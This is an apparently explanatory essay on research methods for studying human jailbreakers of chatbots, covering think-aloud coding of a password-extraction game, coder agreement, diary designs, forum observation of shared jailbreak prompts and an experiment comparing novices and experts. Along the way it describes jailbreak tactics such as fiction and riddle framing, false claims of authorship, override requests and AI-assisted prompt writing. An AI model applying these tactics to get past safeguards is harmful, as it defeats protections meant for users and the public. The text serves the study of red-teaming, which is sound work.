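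The wording of a question also affects the kind of answer people give. They have to remember a specific moment to answer "What were you thinking when you typed this?", but may answer "How do you usually deal with a refusal?" with a theory about themselves. Ericsson and Simon rank an unprompted mention of a goal as better evidence than an answer to "Did you have any goals?", and that answer as better than a "yes" to a question that names the goal. A sensible compromise is to have people think aloud and afterwards replay only the stretches where they went quiet. The live demonstrations in the interviews by Inie and colleagues were not pure thinking aloud, because people were also showing an interviewer their methods.

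### Eight attempts at a password

In a hypothetical online game, a chatbot plays a castle keeper who guards a password. The goal of the game is to get him to reveal it. A player sends eight messages and thinks aloud as she types.

A researcher studies the participant's iteration pattern using a codebook with five moves. A *repeat* sends the same message again. A *modification* keeps the strategy but changes the technique. An *abandonment* drops the strategy for one new to the session, and a *restart* returns to a strategy she dropped earlier. A *probe* is a message she sends to find out how the chatbot behaves, with little hope of getting the password from it. One coder sees only the log of her messages and the chatbot's replies, while another also has the transcript of what she said aloud.

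| Attempt | Message and reply | Spoken thought while typing | Code from the log | Code with the thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the password; refused | "Might as well ask." | Start | Start |
| 2 | Asks again in the same words; refused | "Same again, sometimes they change their minds." | Repeat | Repeat |
| 3 | Asks for a story about a guard who knows the password; gets a story without it | "Okay, asking's dead. Story." | Abandonment | Abandonment |
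| 4 | Asks for the story again, set on a ship; gets it, still without the password | "It did the story, just skipped the word. Keep the story, move it." | Modification | Modification |
| 5 | Asks for the password backwards; the keeper won't spell it but says he is fond of it | "Won't work, but is it the word or the whole topic?" | Abandonment | Probe |
| 6 | Asks for a story in which the guard describes the password without saying it; gets a vague description | "So he'll talk about it. Same story, then, no word." | Restart | Modification |
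| 7 | Claims to have designed the game; refused | "Sick of guards. Somebody online said they just claimed they'd made it." | Abandonment | Abandonment |
| 8 | Asks for a riddle about the password; gets the riddle and, underneath, the answer | "The guard could describe it... so describe it, only shorter... riddle." | Abandonment | Restart |

Three of the seven moves after the start get a different code. At attempt 5, the log contains a new kind of request after two stories, so the first coder reasonably concludes that she has given up on fiction, but her remark indicates that the request was a test. The code for attempt 6 also changes, because she had not dropped the story and so was not returning to it. At attempt 8, a riddle looks like a new strategy, but she got the idea from the guard's description.

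From the log alone, the player appears to abandon her strategy four times in seven moves and try things at random until something works. With her thoughts included, she abandons it only twice and spends most of the session developing the idea that the chatbot will talk about the password as long as it doesn't have to say it. Her thoughts also suggest a heuristic, since at attempts 4 and 6 she keeps the part of the request that the chatbot accepted and changes the part it refused. Two instances are too few to conclude that she follows this rule, but they justify looking for it in other sessions.

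Changing a code does not always correct it. The code for attempt 8 depends on the order in which the player said things. If she had said "riddle" first and noticed the resemblance to the guard afterwards, the coder would have had good reason to leave the attempt coded as an abandonment. Researchers also have to specify in the codebook whether "strategy" means what is in the text or what the player thinks she is doing. Under the first definition, a riddle is not a story, so the coder who had only the log was right. Both definitions are defensible, but a researcher who switches between them will get changes in the codes that have nothing to do with the player.

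Attempt 7 gets the same code either way, but the remark is still useful because it shows that she borrowed the idea. A researcher studying originality would need a second set of codes for where ideas come from.

### From codes to transitions

Researchers describe a pattern by counting which move follows which. The player's seven moves after the start contain six transitions. In the table below, rows show the earlier move and columns show the next one. Each cell gives the count from the log, then the count with the thoughts included. A dash means neither coder found that transition.

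| Earlier move | Repeat | Modification | Abandonment | Restart | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | – | – | 1 / 1 | – | – |
| Modification | – | – | 1 / 1 | – | 0 / 1 |
| Abandonment | – | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | – |
| Restart | – | – | 1 / 0 | – | – |
| Probe | – | 0 / 1 | – | – | – |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the share of times that one move followed another. In the log, an abandonment led to a modification, another abandonment and a restart once each, or a third of the time. With the thoughts included, it led to a modification or a restart half the time each. One session is too little data to draw conclusions from these percentages. A table with 25 cells needs many sessions, and even then, one participant who sends two hundred messages can dominate it unless the researcher calculates the shares for each person first. The researcher also should not count transitions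 across a break between sessions, since a participant who comes back the next day may have forgotten where she was.

In the table, both coders counted one modification followed by an abandonment, but they placed them at different points. The coder working from the log alone placed them at attempts 4 and 5, and the coder who also had the participant's thoughts placed them at attempts 6 and 7. Researchers who compare only the finished tables would mistake this for agreement, so they need to compare the codes message by message first.

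### Whether two coders agree

Two people using the same codebook will agree on some moves by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of moves on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The numerator is how much the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

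Suppose two coders label 100 moves as "same strategy" or "new strategy", and each coder uses each label half the time. By chance they would both choose "same" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the moves and both choose "new" for another 25 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5. If they agree on 80 moves, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means they achieved 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

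The same 80 per cent agreement can be slightly worse than chance. If each coder says "same strategy" for 90 of the 100 moves, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to about −0.11. This could easily happen with jailbreak sessions, where long runs of small rewordings may far outnumber the few changes of strategy that the researcher most wants to find. If a report gives only the percentage of agreement, or only one kappa for the whole codebook, readers may not see that the coders never agreed on a restart.

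Kappa measures whether coders agree with each other, but coders can agree and still be wrong. Two careful people with only the log of the password game might give identical codes to all eight attempts, for a kappa of 1, and both would mistake the probe at attempt 5 for an abandonment. Coders who are to work from the log alone must do so before they see the transcripts, or different people must do it, because coders can't forget a remark like "is it the word or the whole topic?" once they have read it.

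### Whether people know why they did something

The best-known attack on verbal reports is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). It reviews experiments in which people could not say what had influenced them. Sometimes they had not noticed what affected their response, sometimes they did not realise that their response had changed, and sometimes they missed the connection between the two. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explaining their behaviour often offer a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, without consulting any memory of their thinking. In several of the experiments, outside observers identified the causes about as well as the people themselves, as one would expect if both were guessing from common sense.

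In an older experiment, Maier gave people a seemingly accidental hint while they worked on a problem. Those who felt that the solution had come in a flash did not mention the hint afterwards. Similarly, an attacker could scroll past a technique on a forum in the morning, have it come to her as a fresh idea in the afternoon, and sincerely say that she just thought of it. Her spoken thoughts are therefore weak evidence of originality, because they reveal a source only if she remembers it, as the player did at attempt 7.

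Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the experiments in the review had asked for information that people could never have had in short-term memory. One experimenter told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked them why. They couldn't answer from memory, because they hadn't been comparing themselves with the average at the time. Other questions came too long after the event, or concerned what people would have done in different circumstances. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that everyone who reported Maier's solution as a series of steps did mention the hint.

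*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that the experiments themselves had prompted some of the answers. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, which defends a different method of reporting experience, points out that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that reports might be accurate under certain conditions, including when people were coached in how to give them.

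The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached, and these are what a think-aloud session collects. Dulany and O'Connell provide direct evidence that such reports match behaviour: they had people state a rule and then sort a card, and people followed the rule in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Jailbreaking is much messier than sorting cards, but the distinction between what people plan and why they chose that plan still applies. The player's remark "Keep the story, move it" is good evidence of what she was about to do. If she added that she chose stories because chatbots respond well to fiction, a coder should record that as her theory and look for other evidence of why she chose them.

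### Whether talking gets in the way

The other objection concerns insight problems, which an ordinary person can solve but is likely to get stuck on before suddenly seeing the answer. Schooler and colleagues suspected that people can't put the thinking that leads to this moment into words, and that talking disrupts it.

In one experiment, 40 students tried three insight problems and three problems that could be solved step by step. Half thought aloud and half worked silently. Thinking aloud made no difference on the step-by-step problems, but the students who did it solved markedly fewer insight problems. The researchers wondered whether people felt obliged to stick with an approach once they had announced it, so in a second experiment with 80 students, they advised some to try another approach when stuck. Among students who didn't get this advice, those who thought aloud did worse on insight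 problems by 35 percentage points. Among students who did, those who thought aloud still did worse on insight problems, by 22 points, and also did worse on the step-by-step problems, by 29.

Experimenters also remind people to keep talking if they have been silent for 15 seconds. Durkin, who had people think aloud while working on block puzzles in the 1930s, observed that they tended to go quiet just before they saw the answer. A reminder may therefore interrupt people just as they are about to solve the problem.

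Several researchers have since looked for the effect and not found it. Weisberg and Fleck found none with the candle problem, in which people try to fix a candle to a wall with a box of tacks. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, had 40 people talk while they worked and 40 stay silent, on a larger and more varied set of problems. Talking hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on others. Nkenguruke (2026), in *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, added a condition in which people explained themselves and also found no significant change in solution rates. This student thesis had 28 participants, too few to rule out a fairly large effect.

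Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, found very large effects of talking while solving problems. They gave each of 120 students a single problem. The insight problem was to make a deer, made of five lines, face another way by moving one line. Of those who worked silently, 57 per cent solved it, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked. On the non-insight problem, an arithmetic puzzle with letters in place of digits, talking raised the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent. But the students who talked also had to explain the procedure they were using, which is Level 3 and not thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. Having to explain could account for the improvement on the arithmetic puzzle, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi. And because the study used only one problem of each kind, talking could have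 impaired performance on the deer problem because it was spatial, not because it required insight.

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants to measure reactivity, the change in behaviour that comes from being studied. Plain thinking aloud had an average effect on performance close to zero, a correlation of −0.03. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently, and every kind of reporting tended to slow people down. Ericsson was also an author of the theory, but the results fit what the separate experiments would suggest.

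Talking while solving problems can harm performance on one type of task even when its average effect across tasks is near zero. Kiyokawa and Dienes (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, used Bayes factors to reanalyse the data on insight problems. Bayes factors measure how strongly results favour one hypothesis over another, so they can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. Kiyokawa and Dienes concluded that some earlier researchers had been wrong to report that talking did no harm.

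Simply saying one's thoughts aloud probably doesn't disrupt step-by-step work, but it is unclear whether it disrupts sudden insight. Jailbreaking plausibly involves both. Rewording a refused request is step-by-step work with words, the kind of task that talking seems to disrupt least. Getting stuck and then seeing the conversation in a new way, as the player did with her riddle, is much more like an insight problem. If Schooler and colleagues are right, people in think-aloud sessions will find fewer of these new approaches than they would alone, and researchers will conclude that attackers are more methodical and less inventive than they are.

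Researchers can check whether thinking aloud changes participants' behaviour by assigning some of them at random to work in silence. Coders can then label the messages in both groups' logs without knowing who talked. If the silent group changes strategy more often or succeeds sooner, talking has altered the behaviour. The comparison adds little work because researchers have to collect the logs anyway.

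### Studies of neighbouring work

Researchers have used these methods on tasks that resemble jailbreaking. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people with little knowledge of AI try to improve a chatbot that talks users through a recipe. The participants wrote instructions for the chatbot and thought aloud as they tested them. They worked opportunistically and often judged whether an instruction worked from a single reply. They also treated the model much like a person and were reluctant to give it examples of what they wanted.

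These people wanted the chatbot to cooperate and had no safeguard to get past, but their habit of judging from one reply could matter a great deal for someone trying to defeat a safeguard. A model's replies vary, so a beginner who drops a strategy after one refusal may be abandoning one that would have worked on the next try. The player in the password game knew this at attempt 2 but had forgotten it by attempt 7. Think-aloud sessions could help show how often this happens.

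Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, came closer to red teaming. Six people, with between zero and ten years of AI experience, looked for failures in two commercial systems, one for answering questions and one for classifying sentiment. A language model suggested further tests. The participants thought aloud as they formed hunches about where a system would fail, tested them and grouped the failures they found. These failures covered 26 topics, some of which had received little attention in earlier audits. With six participants, the study is better evidence of how such a search can go than of how it usually goes. Because the model suggested tests, a coder also has to work out whether a spoken idea came from the person or the tool.

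The closest comparison for skilled attackers is reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka and colleagues (2020) had 16 reverse engineers revisit a program they had recently analysed and show how they had done it, so the study is closer to stimulated recall than to thinking aloud. The reverse engineers first got an overview of the program, then scanned its parts for anything promising, and finally ran experiments on the pieces that mattered. They mostly read the code in the first two phases and mostly ran it in the last.

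Someone attacking a chatbot over the internet usually can't inspect its safeguards beforehand, so she has to learn about them by sending messages. Some messages that look like failed attacks may therefore be reconnaissance. This is a reason to have a code for probes, and to doubt success rates that count every message as an attempt to defeat the safeguards, but it remains a guess until someone records attackers at work. There appears to be no published think-aloud study from 2025 or 2026 devoted to jailbreaking, and most of the limited direct evidence comes from the live demonstrations that Inie and colleagues recorded in the winter of 2022–23.

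## Diaries and observation over weeks

An interview or think-aloud session usually lasts an hour or two, but some people attack models on and off for months. The player in the password game might think of her riddle two days after the castle keeper last refused her, or find it in someone's post. She might come back after an update and discover that the keeper no longer tells stories. At some point she will lose interest, perhaps without deciding to stop. A researcher who watches her for one afternoon misses all of this, and one who interviews her months later must rely on her memory, since few attackers keep orderly records.

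A diary study follows people while an activity is still going on. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one about people attacking language model safeguards. Recent studies of red teamers use interviews or short sessions. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, 11 professionals completed three sessions and a ten-minute exit interview. The evidence on how well diaries work comes from research on other topics, such as diet and student drinking.

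### When to ask for an entry

Participants can write an entry after each event of a certain kind (event-contingent), at fixed times (interval-contingent), or whenever they receive a randomly timed signal (signal-contingent). UXPA's *Dear Diary*, a guide to diary studies of products, uses these terms.

Random signals work well for studying moods and stray thoughts, because people report what is on their minds at that moment rather than from memory. They are a poor way to record attacks. Someone who attacks a model for three hours a week spends less than 3 per cent of her waking time doing so. If she gets seven signals a day for four weeks, only about five of the 196 will arrive during a session, and each of those will interrupt her.

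A fixed evening entry is easier to keep up, and the researcher can see which days are missing. But by evening, someone who got forty refusals that morning may not remember them separately. Some people may also fill in several days at once, a long-standing worry about paper diaries. Green, Rafaeli and colleagues (2006), in *Paper or plastic?*, sent people random signals and found that the times they wrote down matched the signals too closely to have been made up. Online forms record when each entry is made, so the researcher can check.

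An entry written straight after a session relies least on memory, but the participant has to notice that the session is over and start writing. If there is no entry, the researcher can't tell whether she skipped it or had nothing to report. *The Experience Sampling Method in Monitoring Social Interactions Among Children and Adolescents* raises this problem about event-based diaries in general.

People complete most of the entries that researchers ask for. *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023) reports average completion rates of 75 to 82 per cent in analyses that pool many studies. Some large studies have lower rates. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 Europeans answered 63.4 per cent of their surveys over nine days.

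Compliance also declines over the course of a study, which an average doesn't show. Howard and Lamb sent 196 Canadian students 13 surveys every weekend for 14 weeks, and compliance fell from 88.9 to 70 per cent. A pooled analysis of ten much shorter studies found that it dropped from 83 per cent on the first day to 73 per cent on the fifth. Money helps somewhat, with compliance averaging 82.2 per cent in paid studies and 76.2 per cent in unpaid ones. But surprise bonuses made no difference to Howard and Lamb's students, and those who won a gift card completed fewer surveys the week after.

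*Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of 633 studies, found somewhat higher compliance with event-based entries than with fixed ones. Part of that advantage may not be real, because researchers who rely on participants to report events don't know how many go unreported. The European study avoided this problem by using activity trackers to detect sitting and walking and trigger a survey. People were still more likely to answer those surveys than randomly timed ones, so at least some of the advantage seems real.

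Without a tracker, researchers have to estimate what is missing. In *Occurrence of and Reasons for "Missing Events" in Mobile Dietary Assessments*, Ziesemer, König and colleagues (2020) asked people to photograph everything they ate for eight days. They compared the number of entries with the three or four meals a day that people normally eat, looked for a decline over time and asked participants about meals they remembered leaving out. Entries declined slightly, mostly because people recorded fewer snacks after the first day.

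Attacks don't follow a regular daily pattern as meals do, so a drop in diary entries is hard to interpret. In *Alternating time spent on social interactions and solitude in healthy older adults*, participants completed 90 per cent of the days in a 21-day diary but reported fewer conversations per day as it went on. They may have talked less or grown tired of reporting. A researcher studying attackers needs to know which happened, because the diary is meant partly to record loss of interest in attacking.

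Keeping a diary may also change what people do. Signals sent at random times keep reminding them of the task. People who are asked in the evening about new ideas may start looking for some. Explaining each session could make them more methodical, as giving reasons did for people solving the Tower of Hanoi. Nobody has measured how large these effects are in attackers.

### Ten days of steering an AI assistant

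*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published design. It studied how blind people steer Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. These users tried different wordings to get a different kind of reply, though they had no safeguard to get past, and the researchers wanted to know which wordings they would use in daily life.

Thirteen people enrolled. In a lab session, they practised on five tasks and learned several techniques, such as telling the app their goal. Two withdrew afterwards, and the other 11 kept a diary for ten days. For the first three days they had suggestions, such as trying the app in poor light, and then they chose their own tasks. For each interaction, they sent a link to the conversation with a short note on their goal, how well they knew the place and whether they were short of time. Every evening,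 they also answered four questions, including one about how they could tell whether the app was right.

The researchers allowed about an hour a day for the diary and paid everyone a fixed $300 for the whole study, so that nobody had a financial reason to pad their entries. They asked each person for at least 25 interactions and received between 22 and 48, 363 in total.

Three researchers then labelled the interactions, filling in only what was unmistakable from the photographs, the conversation or the note. If they couldn't tell whether someone had been in a hurry, they left that label blank and asked in an interview within two weeks of the diary. People who label attack logs could do the same, marking a message as a repeat but leaving the reason blank until the attacker explains it.

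Participants' opinions in the lab were a poor guide to what they did at home. Two saw no point in telling the app why they wanted something, but did so repeatedly during the diary study and named it as a favourite technique. In the lab, ten of the 11 liked describing an object's appearance to help the app find it, but this turned up in under 7 per cent of diary interactions, probably because people often didn't know what the object looked like. Participants also came up with their own technique of telling the app what they would be doing in the next photograph.

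The diaries also recorded how people gave up. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues used a clustering program to group the interactions by length and outcome. The groups were 286 short successes, 53 failures that mostly ended early and 24 long conversations with mixed results. All the early failures came from five people. If attackers are split similarly, a researcher who pools everyone's attempts could mistake a few people's habit of quitting for a general pattern.

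The study can't show how often people experiment on their own, because the researchers had taught participants some techniques and asked them to try these. Teaching techniques would be a bigger problem in a diary study of attackers, because it would supply the ideas whose origin the researcher wants to trace.

### A diary for attackers

One possible design, which nobody has tested, would follow 60 adults for four weeks, half of them experienced at jailbreaking and half new to it. The researchers would run a chatbot set up to keep a harmless secret, such as the name of a bakery's next cake, and would change the secret every week. Participants could attack the chatbot whenever they liked, or not at all. The researchers would show them how to fill in the study's forms but would not teach them any strategies.

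By running the chatbot themselves, the researchers get a complete log and can choose when to update its safeguards. Half of the participants, picked at random, would get the update on day 10 and the rest on day 19. If everyone got it on the same day, a reaction to the update would be hard to tell from growing boredom. The drawback is that no forum discusses this chatbot, so participants could borrow general ideas but not tips specific to it.

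Forty of the 60 would keep the diary, and the other 20, also picked at random, would only have their messages logged. If the diary keepers changed strategy more often or kept going longer, the diary would be the likely cause.

A session would count as over after 30 minutes without a message. The server would then send a form, so nobody would have to remember to start one. *Generative Confidants* (2026) used a similar schedule for two weeks with people who sought emotional support from AI. They answered 12 questions after each conversation and could attach the transcript. Eight should be enough here:

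| Question after each session | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|
| What did you want the chatbot to do? | The goal, which may have drifted from the secret |
| Where did your first idea come from? Add a link if you read it somewhere. | Borrowing |
| Where were you when you had it? | Ideas that arrive away from the keyboard |
| Choose one point where you changed your approach. What had you just noticed? | Heuristics |
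| What did you think of but not try? | Ideas that never reach the log |
| Did the chatbot behave differently from last time? | Whether the person noticed an update |
| What happened just before you stopped? | Stopping |
| How much do you want to try again, from 0 to 10? | Loss of interest |

Every evening, participants would fill in a one-minute form on whether they had thought of, read or discussed anything relevant that day. They would do this even on days without a session, to record ideas that would otherwise be lost.

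The log would hold every message and reply with its time and the version of the safeguards. Researchers have collected chat records for much longer than four weeks. Ammari and colleagues (2026), for example, analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages that 36 students sent over an academic year. To match the log with the diary, the team could put both on a single timeline, as researchers did with hackers' keystrokes, network activity and survey answers in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025). The team could also use the log to measure durations. In *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017), researchers gave hackers a list of points to cover in their written reports. The hackers described their activities, but none of them gave the share of time spent on each.

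Researchers should read the diary entries every day, as the team did in *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), an eight-day diary study of how people learn with ChatGPT or Google. That team also took precautions against participants using AI to write their entries, which is especially tempting when they already have a chatbot open. Researchers should pay participants a fixed sum, because a fee per session would reward them for attacking more.

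After the four weeks, an interviewer would replay five or six sessions with each diary keeper. Experienced attackers could also bring older conversations. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people with AI companions filled in a diary retrospectively, using screenshots from their chat history to answer 13 prompts about key moments. This method reaches back further than four weeks, but people choose the moments knowing how things turned out.

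Researchers can estimate the number of entries from other diary studies. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites earlier reviews in which about 53 per cent of the people approached agreed to take part and 7 to 19 per cent of those dropped out. At those rates, the researchers would have to approach about 113 people to enrol 60, and 32 to 37 of the 40 diary keepers would finish. If each had three sessions a week, they would have 384 to 444 sessions in total. The lower total would produce about 243 entries at the European study's 63.4 per cent compliance, and the higher would produce about 364 at 82 per cent.

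Three sessions a week is a guess, and a small pilot should measure the actual rate. If people attacked half as often in the last two weeks, the low estimate would fall to about 183 entries. That would still be enough to compare each person's sessions before and after the update, but not to make confident claims about small groups, since entries by the same person tend to be similar.

### Watching a community

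Researchers can also observe the online communities where attackers meet, without asking anyone to report anything. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and several prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 jailbreak prompts, shared by 803 accounts. Of these accounts, 632 shared only one prompt, and 28 were active for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4.

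Few people would keep a diary for 250 days, but posts reveal little about why someone stops sharing. Shen and colleagues took the 632 accounts as a sign that most sharers are amateurs. Some of these people may equally have become bored, got what they wanted or opened another account.

Observation is much better at tracking how prompts spread. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into families and noted when each family reached a new platform. On average, families appeared on websites 23 days later than on Reddit or Discord. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit because members had asked each other in comments not to repost the prompts in public, to avoid detection. The method detects copied prompts but misses those written by someone who read about an idea and put it in her own words.

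Researchers also can't easily infer from dates how people respond to updates. The earliest and most widespread family of jailbreak prompts stopped spreading after October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's fixes may be the reason, but attackers may instead have moved on to something more interesting.

Reading the discussions closely can give a better idea of what jailbreaking means to people. *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’* (Heuser and Vulpius, 2026) is an ethnographic study of everyday life on two Reddit forums. It describes jailbreaking as one of three playful ways early users got to know generative AI together, often with no particular purpose. This fits what hobbyists told interviewers in 2022. However, people who post on a forum write for an audience, and may leave out the dull hours and the attempts that embarrassed them.

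A forum under observation can also disappear. Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum, one of Shen and colleagues' sources, without warning members (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Jailbreakers are now active across 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to research covered in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Researchers therefore need to save posts as they appear and follow several platforms, or they may mistake a move to another platform for a loss of interest.

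Forum records don't show people who read without posting, and a diary can fill part of that gap. If a diary keeper links to the post that gave her an idea, the researcher can trace the idea back through the forum and compare the post with what she typed into the model.

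## Controlled experiments with human attackers

If a diary keeper links to the post that gave her an idea, a researcher still can't tell whether reading it made her a better attacker, because people who read such posts may already be more patient or more skilled. To find out, the researcher can recruit a group of people, pick half at random to read the post, give everyone the same task and compare the results.

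### What random assignment adds

Suppose 60 people attack the bakery's assistant, and those who use a second chatbot to help write their messages learn the name of the cake more often. The second chatbot may have helped, but people who think of using one may also be more experienced or keener to win. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide who may use it, experience and keenness should be spread about evenly across the two groups, along with everything the researcher didn't think to ask about. A difference in results too large to be chance is then good evidence that the second chatbot caused it. Interviewers can't rule out the other explanations in this way, however many people say the second chatbot was useful.

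Experimenters call anything they compare across groups a factor. They can assign some factors but only measure others. For example, a researcher can give an hour of training to a random half of the participants, but can only record how many years of practice each participant already has.

| Factor | What researchers can only measure | What they can assign |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Years of practice, or how much people think they know | An hour of training on known strategies, or on something unrelated |
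| AI help | Whether people use AI when they attack models on their own | Permission to use an assistant during the task |
| Instructions | How people understand the task | The length, wording and examples of the written brief |
| Incentives | Why people attack models in the first place | A flat fee, a bonus for success or a bonus for a new strategy |

Experiments often include both traits that participants already have and conditions that researchers assign at random, and readers can easily give the two the same weight. If experts beat novices, the reason may be their knowledge, but it may also be their age, confidence or time spent online. If people with AI help beat people without it, and researchers assigned that help at random, those other differences are much less likely to explain the result.

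Random assignment doesn't make volunteers resemble real attackers or follow their group's rules. Someone allowed to use an assistant may not use it, and someone in the other group may use one secretly. The comparison then measures the effect of being allowed to use an assistant rather than the effect of using one.

### Ninety-two people with the same request

In their 2024 jailbreaking experiment, Yu and colleagues measured one factor and assigned another. The experiment targeted GPT-3.5, which is long outdated, but later studies with people have not compared groups as fully.

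The researchers recruited through social media and word of mouth. They asked people to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10 and chose a sample split evenly between scores of 1 to 5 ("novices") and 6 to 10 ("experts"). All 92 participants had used ChatGPT before, and 59 were between 18 and 25. Few rated themselves 8 or higher, so most of the experts had given themselves a 6 or 7, just above the novices' maximum of 5.

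Yu and colleagues then split the novices and the experts in half, making four groups of 23. Half of the novices and half of the experts could use ChatGPT to help them write prompts, and the rest could use no language model except the target. Splitting novices and experts separately was sensible because it put the same number of experts in both conditions. However, the paper doesn't describe how the researchers decided who went into which half, so the halves may have differed in other ways that affected the comparison.

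Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to answer the same request, for help with a believable fake news story, in as much detail as possible. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, but they could not talk to each other. Each received a $15 gift card however well they did. The researchers also told them to keep each query to a single conversation, so that earlier messages would not influence later replies. This made the attempts easier to compare, but it also discouraged people from working up to the request over several messages, as many of the attackers interviewed by Inie and colleagues did. Participants mentioned two ideas only in the survey afterwards. One was to move gradually from a harmless request to the real one, and the rule may explain why nobody had tried it.

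Annotators scored each reply 0 if the model refused, 1 if it did not refuse but gave no useful information, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed one. A participant's "maximum gain" was their best score, and their "accumulated success" was the sum of their scores. Experts tended to do better on both measures, and some novices got only refusals. Yu and colleagues graph these differences but report no significance test.

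Both outcomes depend on persistence as well as skill. Suppose each of a person's attempts has a 10 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer. After five attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. After twenty, it is 88 per cent. Two equally skilled people can therefore get different best scores because one stopped sooner, and the sum of scores grows with every extra success. Persistence may be part of what makes experts good, so a researcher shouldn't simply correct for it. She can report everyone's results after the first five or ten attempts alongside the final ones to show how much of the difference comes from making more attempts.

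### How novices and experts went about it

At the start, 39 of the 46 novices typed in the request unchanged, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. This gap of 61 percentage points is far too large to be due to sampling chance, even with only 46 people in each group. All of the unchanged requests failed. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too.

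Yu and colleagues suggest that the experts knew ChatGPT's restrictions and didn't bother with an approach as obvious as a plain request. That is plausible, though some novices may have tried it just to see how the model would respond, as the player did with the fifth message in the password game.

Most experts copied well-known patterns, and often reused the same keywords and the same names for imaginary AI models. The paper reports the number who imitated existing prompts as "n=41, 95.3%", but 41 of the 46 experts is 89.1 per cent. The 95.3 per cent figure matches 41 of 43, so perhaps the researchers left three experts out of this count. They do not explain the different total, and they use 46 when they report how many experts typed the plain request. Either percentage supports the conclusion that nearly all the experts borrowed from existing prompts.

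The researchers reported being surprised that the novices' prompts were more varied than the experts'. Novices found their own ways to disguise the purpose of a request, including a new pattern, claiming to protect someone from harm. Everyone who used that approach got at least one detailed answer. The proposed explanation is that famous examples had primed the experts, crowding out other ideas.

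If this explanation is true, an organisation that trains its red team on a catalogue of known attacks might be getting more successes but fewer new ideas. The experiment can't establish it, because participants' knowledge was measured rather than assigned, and people who study existing jailbreaks may prefer proven methods anyway. The paper also doesn't count the different approaches in each group, so "more varied" is the coders' impression. A researcher could test the explanation directly by recruiting only novices, showing a random half of them ten famous patterns and counting the strategies each half uses.

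The 46 participants allowed to use ChatGPT used it in several ways. Nine asked it to write the whole prompt, but it refused because they had made their purpose obvious. Others asked for one component, such as a pretext or an imaginary setting, or had it reword a draft. Seven knew that a more complicated prompt might work better, and some attempts involved using ChatGPT to make a draft more complicated. One participant let ChatGPT run the attack, passing the target's replies back to it so that it could adjust its approach. Yu and colleagues observe that these methods tended to require more knowledge than working alone. If so, AI might help experts more than novices, and a two-factor design can in principle detect such a difference.

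### Whether AI help made a difference

Yu and colleagues compared the average maximum gain of the 46 people assigned access to ChatGPT with that of the 46 assigned no access. They used a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the random variation expected in that difference. They report t = −1.4373 and p = 0.1159. Because p is above their chosen threshold of 0.1, they conclude that the difference was not statistically significant.

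A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI help had no effect. The paper calls it the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is a common mistake. A large p value doesn't make it likely that AI help is useless, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

Statistical power measures this. It is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, with a p value threshold of 0.05. They express the size of the difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual scores spread around their average. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80 per cent power is roughly

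d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n).

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. For n = 46, d is 2.80 × 0.209, or about 0.58. A small correction for estimating the spread from the data raises it to nearly 0.6. With the study's looser threshold of 0.1, d would be about 0.52.

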